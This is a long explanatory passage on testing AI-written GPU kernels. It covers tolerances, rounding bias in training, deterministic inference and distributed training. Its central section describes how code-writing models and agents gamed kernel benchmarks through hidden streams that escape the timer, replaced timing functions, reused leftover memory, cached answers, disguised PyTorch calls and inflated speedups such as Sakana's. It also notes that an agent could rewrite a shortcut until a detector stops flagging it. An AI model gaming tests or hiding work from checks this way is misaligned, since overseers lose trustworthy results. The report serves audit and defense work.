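Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1 percent violated at least one requirement. In 1,043 kernels, or 39.5 percent, the failure did not depend on a numerical tolerance: the kernel mishandled NaN or infinity, gave different results on repeated runs, reused the storage of an earlier output, or crashed. The standard test passed 1,487 kernels that the gates rejected, while the gates passed only 14 that the standard test rejected.

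Some of these faults are serious. One matrix multiplication kernel returns the same piece of memory on every call, so a second call overwrites the result of the first. Its recorded speedup of 4.04 came from reusing that memory. Another kernel returns NaN for an ordinary input of one million.

However, 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed the gate for NaN and infinity, and without that gate the figure falls from 39.5 percent to 8.7 percent, or 229 kernels. A kernel can easily fail this gate. In CUDA, a natural way to write relu is `fmaxf(x, 0)`, which returns the larger of two numbers. If `x` is NaN, `fmaxf` returns 0, whereas PyTorch's relu returns NaN.

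Shah and Shrestha argue that a kernel should return NaN wherever its PyTorch reference does. Each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so a kernel that returns an ordinary number where the module returns NaN has changed the operation. They also give a practical reason from training their own model, when a drifting parameter produced a NaN near step 250 and that was how they discovered the problem. A kernel that turned the NaN into a zero would have let training continue on bad numbers.

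However, the task did not mention the requirement. The language model was given only a short PyTorch program and a generator of ordinary random numbers, and the two researchers admit that the gate may test behavior the kernel's author never meant to support. Their case seems strong for training, where a NaN can serve as an alarm, but weaker for a kernel whose inputs have already been checked. For a reader who rejects the requirement altogether, the relevant figure is 8.7 percent, or 42.9 percent for violations of any kind, most of which depend on a tolerance.

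The gates don't seem to be simply too strict, since they passed seven kernels that the researchers had verified in other ways and rejected 19 that the researchers had broken on purpose. The two researchers also traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, eight faulty in a way that depends on the tolerance, and seven out of scope. They chose the sample to cover every type of failure, so its proportions don't apply to the whole collection, but it shows that some rejections aren't caused by bugs.

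Shah and Shrestha got a much milder result when they tested 213 CUDA kernels from a second collection, which the company Sakana AI had published from its own AI system. Sakana had marked all 213 correct, but 43 violated a requirement, not counting failures in number formats the kernels weren't written for. Most of the 43 broke at a new shape, and only one kernel returned wrong values on varied inputs at the original shape. The 62.1 percent therefore describes only one set of training examples, and neither set shows how often kernels fail after a company has reviewed them and put them into production.

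### How tight a tolerance can be

The softmax kernel passed at width 1,025 because the tolerance was too wide. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets tolerances by measurement rather than habit. For each operation and number format, the method runs a correct kernel many times, records the largest error in each run, and multiplies the 95th percentile of those errors by 1.5. For attention in a 16-bit format, this lowered the tolerance from 0.05 to about 0.00002.

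The new tolerances raised detection from 73.2 to 82.4 percent across 2,467 runs of seven faulty kernels. False alarms on correct kernels rose from none to 20 in 1,882 runs. Much of the gain came from the softmax fault, whose detection rose from 28 to 66 percent in one 16-bit version. Detection of this fault could never reach 100 percent, because the faulty kernel gives the right answer when the row fills its block.

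At a false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent, a team that runs 5,000 such tests a night would have more than 50 false alarms to investigate every morning, and engineers tend to switch off tests that keep failing for no reason. The method also needs a kernel already known to be correct, and a new operation may not have one. Sarkar measured everything on one model of GPU, with planted faults.

Developers of widely used libraries have the same trouble. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) traces a real bug in vLLM, an open-source library for running language models. A kernel read from the wrong memory location when a sequence with saved state began partway through a chunk of data. For most chunk sizes, the test set both tolerances to 0.5, and it compared only a small slice of the output. The developers fixed the bug and tightened the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01. A second fault in the same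 code remained until a later release.

Tolerances also seem to loosen with time. From the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they tightened them. One would expect this if raising the tolerance is the quickest way to make a failing test pass, although some of the changes were surely justified.

Shi instead calculates a separate error limit for every number in the output, based on the input and on how rounding errors accumulate in that operation. On one GPU, this caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and it raised no false alarms in the main set of 33,960 runs of correct kernels. The method avoids the usual trade-off between missed faults and false alarms, at least for the 13 operations in the study. However, someone has to write down where the kernel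 rounds and in which format, and that requires numerical knowledge few people have.

### When the numbers are right and the kernel still fails

An output test doesn't show which code did the calculation. If the task is to write a matrix multiplication and the kernel calls NVIDIA's library instead, the output will be right at every shape and tolerance. Whether this is cheating depends on the task, since many production kernels legitimately call a library.

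*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a kernel relies on calls to library functions. It records which functions the kernel calls, replaces the result of a suspect call with random noise, and runs the kernel again. If the final output changes, the kernel relied on that call. The audit combines this with up to 16 kinds of output test and with timing checks. The paper compares the audit's verdicts with those of six existing tests on 716 kernels.

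Of the kernels that an existing test had accepted and the audit could decide, between 51.7 and 66.9 percent failed the audit, depending on the test. On the two main collections of AI-written CUDA kernels, the audit found forbidden library use in 51.9 to 67.5 percent of the accepted kernels, but wrong output in only 4.0 to 10.1 percent. The researchers had imposed the library ban themselves for these collections, and the models' original instructions contained no general ban. The wrong-output figures are therefore more relevant to a company that wants fast, correct code and doesn't mind whether it uses a library.

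The existing tests also raised false alarms. Each rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, or 5.2 to 12.2 percent.

Two people then examined 120 of the kernels without seeing the verdicts. The audit had failed an estimated 96 percent of the kernels they considered faulty, but had passed only 63 percent of those they considered clean. This was partly because the audit and the reviewers applied different rules. The audit failed one handwritten kernel in which NVIDIA's library took up 99.6 percent of the GPU time, but both reviewers cleared it because its description said that it left the matrix multiplications unchanged. The reviewers also disagreed with each other on 29 of the 120 kernels, and a third person decided those cases. By the reviewers' standard, roughly half of the accepted kernels in the main collections were still faulty.

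Because the audit is strict, it approves fewer kernels. It reached no verdict on 147 of the 716 kernels. When Li and colleagues used it to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks, it approved a kernel for only 62. Reviewers found one of those 62 unsafe and had not looked at another. The six existing tests approved kernels for 40 to 90 percent of the tasks, and 15 to 40 percent of those kernels were unsafe. For the 170 tasks where the audit approved no kernel, a team relying on it would have to keep an older kernel or ask an expert.

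### How much a pass rules out

Better tests can cover any case that somebody has thought of. Testing awkward shapes catches the softmax fault, testing negative inputs catches the relu shortcut, and repeating runs catches a kernel that reuses its output memory. None of these tests requires reading the code, and a company that already runs `allclose` could add most of them in a few days. Given these results, it would be hard to defend accepting an AI-written kernel after testing it on only five random inputs of one shape.

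A longer series of passes can still miss rare failures. If a kernel fails on a fraction *p* of random inputs, it passes *n* independent draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A kernel that fails 45 percent of the time has a one-in-20 chance of passing five draws. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 draws. At that rate, a kernel that runs a million times a day would fail about a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that real inputs resemble the random ones. The relu shortcut would pass any number of tests on inputs drawn from between 0 and 1.

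For a few simple operations, a test can cover every possible input value. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values, so a tester can put them all in one array and check relu on each. Even adding two 16-bit numbers has only 4.3 billion cases, which a GPU can work through quickly. Passing such a test shows that the kernel handles every value correctly at one array length, on one chip, and in one compiled version, but the same kernel could still fail on a longer array.

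A well-known bug appears only when arrays are very large. Many kernels store positions in a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. A table of 65,536 rows and 40,000 columns has 2.6 billion entries, so the position overflows and the kernel reads or writes the wrong memory. Tests on tables with fewer than 2.1 billion entries don't trigger the overflow. One large table is enough to check for it, but the test takes several gigabytes of memory, and the tester has to know to try it.

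Whether a kernel gives the right result can also depend on its earlier calls. Li and colleagues found one that was right on the first call and wrong on the second and third. Their audit caught this by calling the kernel repeatedly, but it missed a fault they had planted, in which a kernel returned an outdated stored result. They define a pass to mean only that the audit detected no violation in what it examined.

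A finite set of runs can't justify a stronger claim unless it covers every case or comes with an argument that the untested cases behave like the tested ones. For a short kernel, a person may be able to supply that argument by reading the code, for example by seeing that the spare slots contain minus infinity at any width. *Lean-Assisted Reasoning for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, known as *LARK* (2026), tries to supply it with machine-checked proof instead.

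## When is a small numerical difference a bug?

An auditor can't demand identical bits, because correct kernels may add numbers in different orders. Even PyTorch doesn't guarantee that summing every row of a table gives the same bits for a row as summing that row alone. The reference implementation also rounds, so a mismatch doesn't show which output is further from the exact result. An auditor therefore needs to know how much error rounding alone can cause, and whether the errors tend to cancel.

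### The error in a long sum

Machine epsilon, written ε, is the gap between 1 and the next larger number a format can hold. In the 32-bit format it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When a kernel adds a term to a running total near 1, it rounds to the nearest available number, so the error is at most half of ε. This maximum error is roughly proportional to the size of the running total, called the *scale*.

A sum of N terms involves about N roundings. If each one had the largest possible error in the same direction, the result would be off by ½ × N × ε × scale. Normally some go up and some go down, and the total error grows with the square root of N, as it does for the gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. A single rounding is typically off by about 0.3 × ε, so the whole sum is typically off by 0.3 × ε × √N × scale. In their twelve-gate verifier, Shah and Shrestha allow about

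4 × ε × √N × scale

which is more than ten times the typical error. For 4,096 terms and a scale of 1, the limit is 4 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 64, or about 0.00003. A tolerance of 0.01 is over 300 times looser. A kernel that always rounded in the same direction could be off by as much as 0.00024, eight times the limit, and would still pass easily at 0.01.

The formula only works with the ε of the format the kernel uses. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, ε is about 0.008. If a kernel kept its running total in that format, the limit for 4,096 terms would be 2, which is useless for a result near 1. Kernels therefore usually read 16-bit inputs, keep the total in 32 bits and round once at the end. On NVIDIA chips since the Ampere generation, PyTorch can also run 32-bit operations in a faster mode called TF32, which reads only the first 10 of the 23 bits in each input's fraction. This mode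 is off by default for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions, so an auditor who assumed full precision might reject a correct convolution.

### One tolerance for every kernel

It isn't obvious which tolerance a KernelBench result refers to. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for one team's own tests. By July 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave 0.0001 as the benchmark's default, while Shah and Shrestha still call 0.01 the common setting. Both may be right, since research groups run different versions of the benchmark and often change the tolerance.

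Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001. They consider 0.0001 too strict because it was meant for comparing two PyTorch programs that add in the same order. On KernelBench's simplest tasks, 99 percent of GPT-5.5's kernels passed at 0.001 and 83 percent at 0.0001. The stricter tolerance also raised the model's average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25, apparently because the kernels that failed were slow. The formula supports a tolerance looser than 0.0001 for long sums, since it gives a limit of about 0.0005 for a million terms at scale 1, but for 4,096 terms 0.0001 is already well above the limit.

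Correct kernels vary too much in their numerical error for one tolerance to suit them all. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports the largest errors of correct GPU kernels, measured against a 32-bit calculation on a CPU. These ranged from about 0.000000004 for softmax in 32 bits to about 0.5 for matrix multiplication in bfloat16, and they grew with the size of the matrix. The size of the output also matters. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed KernelBench, it removed 43 tasks for various faults, including outputs so small that they fell within the tolerance of 0.01. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab then revised tasks to produce larger and more varied outputs, as described in its *KernelBench v0.1*.

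Working libraries can set very loose tolerances. PyTorch's default relative tolerance for bfloat16 is 0.016, and Shi found that 45 percent of the bfloat16 settings in 11 libraries were at least that loose. AMD's tests for mixture-of-experts kernels used an absolute tolerance of 100. One proposal would replace it with limits calculated from the number format and the length of the sum. A benchmark script on Hugging Face accepts errors of up to 15 percent of the largest value in an 8-bit kernel's output. If the largest value is 100, the kernel can return 0 where the right answer is 14 and still pass.

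*MetaKernelBench* (2026) bases its tolerance on PyTorch's error. It recalculates the reference in 64 bits, measures the ordinary PyTorch result against it, and allows the kernel's largest error to be up to three times PyTorch's. If PyTorch is off by at most 0.002, the kernel may be off by up to 0.006. Nobody has to choose a tolerance for each operation, but where PyTorch is inaccurate, an inaccurate kernel will pass too.

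### Correct rounding that ruined a training run

All these rules limit the error in one call, but training repeats the calculation thousands of times, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose rounding shifts a weight by one millionth at every step. After 10,000 steps, the weight will typically be off by 0.0001 if the shifts go in random directions, and it will be off by 0.01 if they all go the same way.

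FlashAttention is a widely used kernel that calculates attention in blocks to save memory. For more than two years, people who used it to train the small language model GPT-2 in bfloat16 reported that the loss, the measure of the model's error, exploded after several thousand steps of normal training. Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*. They recorded the exact sequence of training data from a failed run, replayed it, and changed one part of the calculation at a time.

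Turning off the division into blocks didn't help, but replacing FlashAttention with ordinary attention in the second of the model's 12 layers did. The two researchers narrowed the problem down to one multiplication, in which the kernel weights each word's values by the attention it receives. Doing only this step in 32 bits made training stable.

The failure starts when two words tie for the highest score. Softmax subtracts the row's highest score from every score in the row before taking exponentials, so each tied word gets a weight of exp(0), which is exactly 1. The kernel then adds their values without scaling them down, and in the failing layer some of those values were mostly negative.

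Bfloat16 numbers between −2 and −4 are multiples of 1/64. The sum of two of them lies between −4 and −8, where the format can hold only multiples of 1/32, so the sum is either a number the format can hold or exactly halfway between two such numbers. The standard rule rounds about half of the halfway cases up and half down. But the kernel also adds small negative amounts from the other words, and these push each halfway case past the midpoint, so it rounds to the more negative number. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399 and the kernel stores −4.71875. When the sum isn't near a midpoint, rounding usually moves it only slightly in the other direction, so the errors don't cancel.

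The backward pass multiplies the kernel's output by a gradient, which also tended to be negative in the affected positions. The product was therefore too high, and the error went into the updates for one of the layer's weight matrices. The errors had similar patterns across words and steps, so they pushed the matrix in the same direction until training collapsed.

Each individual rounding was correct. The closest bfloat16 number to −4.70399 is −4.71875, and the 0.3 percent error is well within PyTorch's default tolerance. A test using random values centered on zero would probably miss the bias, because positive and negative values would round in opposite directions.

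Qiu and Yao's repair makes softmax subtract a different number whenever there is a tie, so that no weight equals 1. This doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, so a check that ignores rounding would find the stable and unstable kernels equivalent. With the repair, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion. Qiu and Yao analyzed only this failure. They found similar ties and patterns in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, but don't claim that its training would fail.

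The original kernel had no bug by the usual standard of error per call, but that standard is too weak for training. An auditor should also use inputs saved from a real training run to check whether the errors average to zero.

### A missing word

A tiny error can also matter immediately if the next step is a choice. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, describes an object detector whose outputs on different systems agreed to within 0.00001. The differences still reordered the candidate boxes and changed which objects the detector reported. Sorting the candidates by a fixed rule solved the problem.

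A language model makes such a choice for every token, a word or piece of a word. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one of them to a mismatch in precision on Google's TPU chips. Claude calculated the probabilities of the next token in bfloat16. By default, the chips' compiler, XLA, may convert some operations to 32 bits because they run faster that way. Operations that should have identified the same most probable token therefore ran at different precisions, and sometimes that token dropped out of consideration.

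In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which bfloat16 stores as 0.4004. If one operation sets the cutoff at the highest 32-bit probability, 0.4012, and another compares the stored bfloat16 values with that cutoff, the most probable token falls below it.

Anthropic's engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they released a rewrite that fixed the numerical mismatch behind the missing tokens, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a more serious fault. The code used a fast, approximate search to find the most probable tokens, and on TPUs this search sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before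 or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic withdrew the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, nine or ten days after releasing it (the postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as the release date). It withdrew the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users complained of problems consistent with the fault. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which it occurred. The evaluations' failure to catch the problem weakens the case for relying on overall scores, such as OpenAI's comparison of GSM8K results on Jalapeño and NVIDIA chips.

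The precision mismatch was expected under the compiler setting, but the wrong search results came from a compiler bug. Either could make the most probable token disappear. Anthropic switched to an exact search and moved some operations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

### Getting the same bits every time

The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A deterministic kernel returns the same bits whenever it runs on the same inputs and system. Many kernels are already deterministic. For example, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

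Users of a language model can still get different answers to the same prompt, because a server processes requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change a kernel's result. In September 2025 Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

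A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, regardless of the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one configuration for all shapes. For attention, it split long texts into pieces of a fixed size. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 or a different number, depending on the load. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

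Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, and its deterministic matrix multiplication was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such kernels slow down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers, and require engineers to write new versions of existing kernels.

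The extra time lets an auditor use Yang's bit-for-bit comparison after any change that should not affect the arithmetic. An unexplained difference between two runs of the same kernel may point to a race condition. An engineer can also replay a failure and change one thing at a time, as Qiu and Yao did.

Reproducibility can improve training as well. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another updates its weights, and small numerical differences cause the two programs to compute different probabilities for the same answer. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the software corrected for this mismatch. When the two programs' results were identical to the bit, training went smoothly without the correction.

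A deterministic kernel can still return the same wrong answer every time. The softmax kernel that fills its spare slots with zeros does this, as does the relu shortcut on negative numbers. Biased rounding can also be repeatable. Thinking Machines promises identical bits only for a given type of GPU and software version, so when a model ports kernels from one company's chips to another's, as Claude did for AMD's, the auditor has to choose a tolerance again.

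## Can reviewers catch code written to fool the benchmark?

Systems that write kernels keep whatever code scores well, so benchmark shortcuts, unlike rounding errors, cluster where the test is weak. This can happen without any person or model planning it.

### How a score selects for shortcuts

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write CUDA kernels by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A kernel with the wrong output scored zero. A kernel with the right output scored

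0.3 + (PyTorch's time ÷ the kernel's time)

A correct kernel scores 1.3 if it matches PyTorch's speed and 10.3 if it is timed at ten times that speed, even if the timing is wrong.

In the simpler version of the training, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and the method rescaled each score using the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose 15 attempts fail and score 0, and the other scores 1.3 by calling PyTorch's own function instead of doing the work. The average is then 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.31, so the successful attempt is almost four standard deviations above the average, and training pushes the model strongly toward calling PyTorch. The push would be just as strong if that attempt had scored 0.1, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the rescaled score would be the same.

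Baronio and colleagues saw frequent copying in a small model that did poorly on the tasks. Using a more capable model helped because it could earn points legitimately, but it also took shortcuts.

A system can also find shortcuts without any training. In an evolutionary search, a language model proposes many versions of a kernel. The search program keeps the fastest ones that pass the tests and shows them to the model as examples for the next round. If one version in a thousand exploits the timer, it will probably look like the fastest, and the search will build on it.

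### Faults in the timer

A program sends work to a GPU through queues called streams, and it can continue without waiting for that work to finish. KernelBench's timer originally covered only the main stream, so work on another stream could keep running after the timer stopped and still finish before the correctness check.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that 82 of 250 kernels from their early training exploited this fault, which produced a false 18-fold overall speedup. They tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but more inputs can't expose a shortcut whose outputs are right. They fixed the fault by making the timer wait for every stream. GitHub users then found that some code returned an object that did its calculation only when the test compared the outputs, after the timer had stopped. The harness, the program that runs and times the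 kernels, now checks that the output is an ordinary array with memory allocated to it.

The paper originally claimed an average speedup of 17.7x. Its revised results give an average of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x, so a few kernels with very large speedups still account for much of the average.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes more timing faults, which NVIDIA's researchers found when they ran agents on a benchmark of 235 tasks. Some agents replaced the timing functions themselves, and the harness now checks that those functions are still at their original memory addresses. In another case, a program recorded its GPU work to replay it with less overhead, which is a standard technique. But the kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The first run did the calculation and passed the check, while the timed replays did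 nothing. This could easily be an honest mistake, and a reviewer could overlook it because each line of the source looks reasonable.

A kernel written to fool a benchmark's timer can cause bugs in production. If it returns while its work is still running on another stream, the next operation may read an unfinished result.

### Leftover memory, fixed inputs and borrowed answers

A test usually runs the reference implementation first. When the program releases the reference's output, the correct numbers stay in the GPU's memory until something overwrites them. If the kernel's output array then gets the same memory, a kernel that writes nothing appears correct. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference output until the comparison is over, so the kernel's output array can't get that memory.

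Some kernels in CUDA-L1 stored an earlier answer and returned it when an input had the same memory address as before. NVIDIA's harness copies the inputs and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes on each timed run, so a kernel can no longer use an address to find an old answer.

Fixed inputs allow shortcuts like the relu kernel that returned its input unchanged. Li and colleagues also found code that reduced the batch size or other task dimensions, which left less to compute. Sometimes the task itself is flawed. One KernelBench task performed a convolution, averaged the results into a single channel and applied softmax across that channel. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the answer doesn't depend on the convolution. A kernel that used this fact ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source still contains the convolution's loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can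 drop them. A reviewer who skimmed the code would see a complete convolution, although a comment near the end explains that the softmax is always 1. Calling this cheating seems harsh, because the output is right for every input. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since repaired tasks of this kind.

A kernel can also get its answer from PyTorch. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes several ways that generated code hid this. Some code called PyTorch and then ran a custom kernel that only copied the result. Other code ran a custom kernel and ignored its output, or defined one and never called it. A rule that only requires a custom kernel in the source would accept all of these. Baronio and colleagues gave a score of zero to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. Their stronger model had been writing its own version of easy steps such as relu while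 leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch.

Borrowed answers do little harm in production, but a kernel that depends on leftover memory is far more dangerous because the memory will contain something else outside the test.

Lin and colleagues also saw submissions that carried precompiled machine code as a string of text and loaded it at run time. This leaves someone reading the source with nothing to review. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, makes such submissions subject to manual review.

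### Sakana's hundredfold speedup

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025), and up to 381 times for one operation. The median speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was only 1.34 times.

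Users on X tried the kernels within days. One found that they made training three times slower, as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* recounts, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI wrote that the original code was subtly wrong. Sakana's published correction, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits a reader called @main_horse with showing that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. The description fits the leftover-memory fault. Sakana apologized, said the system had also exploited weaknesses in the tasks, and repaired its harness.

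Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary new results were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times as fast as before, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That range includes the original median. The largest speedups, which had made the news, were the results that most needed checking.

That September, Sakana's researchers released a benchmark called robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes its tests, which use several input configurations and several sets of starting weights, and for many tasks also cover the backward pass. The researchers also ran their new system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 without the tasks they considered compromised.

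Cheating accounts for only part of that drop. The researchers excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them only because a language model had rated PyTorch's version inefficient. The excluded tasks include multiplication by a diagonal matrix, for which a kernel using correct algebra ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch.

Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels still needed filtering a year after the announcement. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 tasks, starting with the fastest supposedly correct Sakana kernel for each task. If a review found that the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the next fastest replaced it.

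### A speed limit set by the hardware

Some false claims are physically impossible, and an auditor can reject them without reading any code. Suppose a kernel reads 1 GB of numbers, changes each one and writes 1 GB back. It has to move 2 GB through the GPU's main memory, and an NVIDIA H100 can move at most 3.35 TB per second. The kernel therefore needs at least

2 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.0006 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds

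If the timer reports 0.1 milliseconds, the kernel skipped work or did some of it while the timer wasn't running. The calculation assumes that the data start and finish in main memory. A small table may still be in the chip's cache from the previous run, which is why NVIDIA's harness clears the cache before each timed run.

For operations that involve more arithmetic, the processor may set the limit instead. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the limit for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bfloat16. On an H100, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.029. The two can overlap, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds.

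This check would have exposed the relu shortcut, which was scored as 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The table in that task holds 1.6 billion numbers, so a kernel that reads and writes all of them in 32 bits must move about 12.9 GB. An H100 needs at least 3.8 milliseconds to move that much data. Stanford's lab reports about 7 milliseconds for PyTorch's relu on its enlarged task, so a kernel 374 times as fast would take about 0.02 milliseconds.

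Wafer, a startup, caught a false result in much this way. Its *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel for AMD's MI300X that seemed to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel used 256 bytes more shared memory than the chip has and returned garbage, which passed the test because the correct values were far smaller than the tolerance. It ran in 0.020 milliseconds. Reading the weights alone (1.07 GB) in that time would require 54 TB per second, far beyond the MI300X's limit and 16 times the H100's. Wafer's engineers noticed the implausible speed and ran their existing defenses again by hand, but the kernel still passed. They then added a rule that repeated runs must give identical bits. The rule catches this kernel, but it would also reject a correct kernel whose atomic adds finish in varying order.

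The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the work required. If an auditor treats multiplication by a diagonal matrix as a full matrix multiplication, the limit for the 4,096-by-4,096 case is 0.138 milliseconds. A legitimate kernel only needs to read one matrix and write another, which could take as little as 0.02 milliseconds, so the auditor would wrongly flag it as cheating. NVIDIA's tool for calculating limits uses the shapes of the arrays but not their values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to examine both the kernel and the limit.

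The check also misses moderate cheating when PyTorch is slow. If PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds for a job whose physical minimum is 0.6 milliseconds, a false fivefold speedup gives 1.2 milliseconds, which is still above the minimum.

### Rules in a live competition

NVIDIA's run-time checks and a language model that reads the source code together rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The largest group, 259, calculated in a less precise format than the task required. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision in some circumstances, so this is the least clear-cut offense on their list. The other 330 make up about 8 percent of submissions. People review a kernel by hand only when it could become the benchmark's new baseline, the time that later kernels have to beat.

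Competitions test the rules harder, because participants can read the evaluation code and try again. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a defense that ran during three competitions for AMD kernels. Experts supplied the first static rules, which look for known shortcuts in the source. KernelGuard adds a cautious version of the hardware limit and a language model that examines submissions. When the model reports a shortcut with high confidence, the finding becomes a new rule that takes little compute to run and that a person can inspect.

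Before the organizers added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 percent) were identified as hacks. Afterward, 152 of 40,998 (0.37 percent) were. Some participants may have stopped trying to cheat because they expected to be caught, which would also be a success. But both figures exclude any shortcut that got past the rules, the model and the organizers, since it would count as an honest submission.

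Reviewers could not have read every submission. The competitions received about 5,700 a day for 32 days. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken 60 people working full time, and a difficult kernel takes longer than five minutes to review.

The rule-based detector, *KernelGuard*, is free to download from PyPI, so other organizers can use it. Participants can also run it on their own code before they submit, so an agent could keep rewriting a shortcut until the detector no longer flags it.

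### What people noticed, and what rules caught

People found several of the important faults first. An outside reader exposed Sakana's memory fault, GitHub users found the delayed calculation in CUDA-L1, and Wafer's engineers questioned the 104-fold speedup. Language models were first to flag the four shortcuts that Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests had missed, and people then confirmed them. Once people had described a fault, rules could be used to check for it in thousands of submissions.

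Rules that recognize particular code go out of date within months. Wafer had taken most of its defenses from the CUDA-L1 developers, and by January 2026 a kernel had got past them. That same month, KernelBench's developers added a program that searches source code for known shortcuts. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (2025) describes its list of shortcuts as "by no means complete" and not a replacement for run-time checks. Repairs to the harness last longer. A timer that waits for every stream includes any work a kernel hides on a second stream, however the model writes the kernel. Language-model agents can now make some of these repairs, as *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes.

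Stanford's lab still recommends "carefully inspecting any outputs that achieve high scores", even after all the automated checks, because new shortcuts appear when developers block the old ones. Some developers do inspect outputs manually. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists manual review among the defenses of a system called Recursive, but lists only automatic defenses for several other systems.

The advice makes good use of scarce experts, but these cases are weaker evidence for reading code than they seem. Sakana's critics ran the kernels and Wafer's engineers looked at a timing result. An implausible number or a failed rerun made them suspicious, and reading the code then helped explain the problem. A shortcut that made a kernel appear only 5 percent faster would give nobody a reason to look. We also can't tell from these cases how many shortcuts experts read and approved. Sakana's own researchers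 had published theirs as genuine speedups, and outsiders could correct them only because the company had released the code, which they couldn't do for a kernel kept inside a company.

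## Why distributed training code is hard to test

Outsiders could check Sakana's kernels because each one ran on a single GPU. Code that coordinates thousands of chips is harder to rerun, even for the company that owns the chips. The arithmetic in communication code is simple, mostly addition, but the result depends on what each chip sends, to which other chip, and when.

### A sum that travels around a ring

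In data-parallel training, every chip holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate adjustments to it, known as a gradient. An operation called all-reduce adds up the gradients and leaves the same total on every chip, so all the copies change in the same way.

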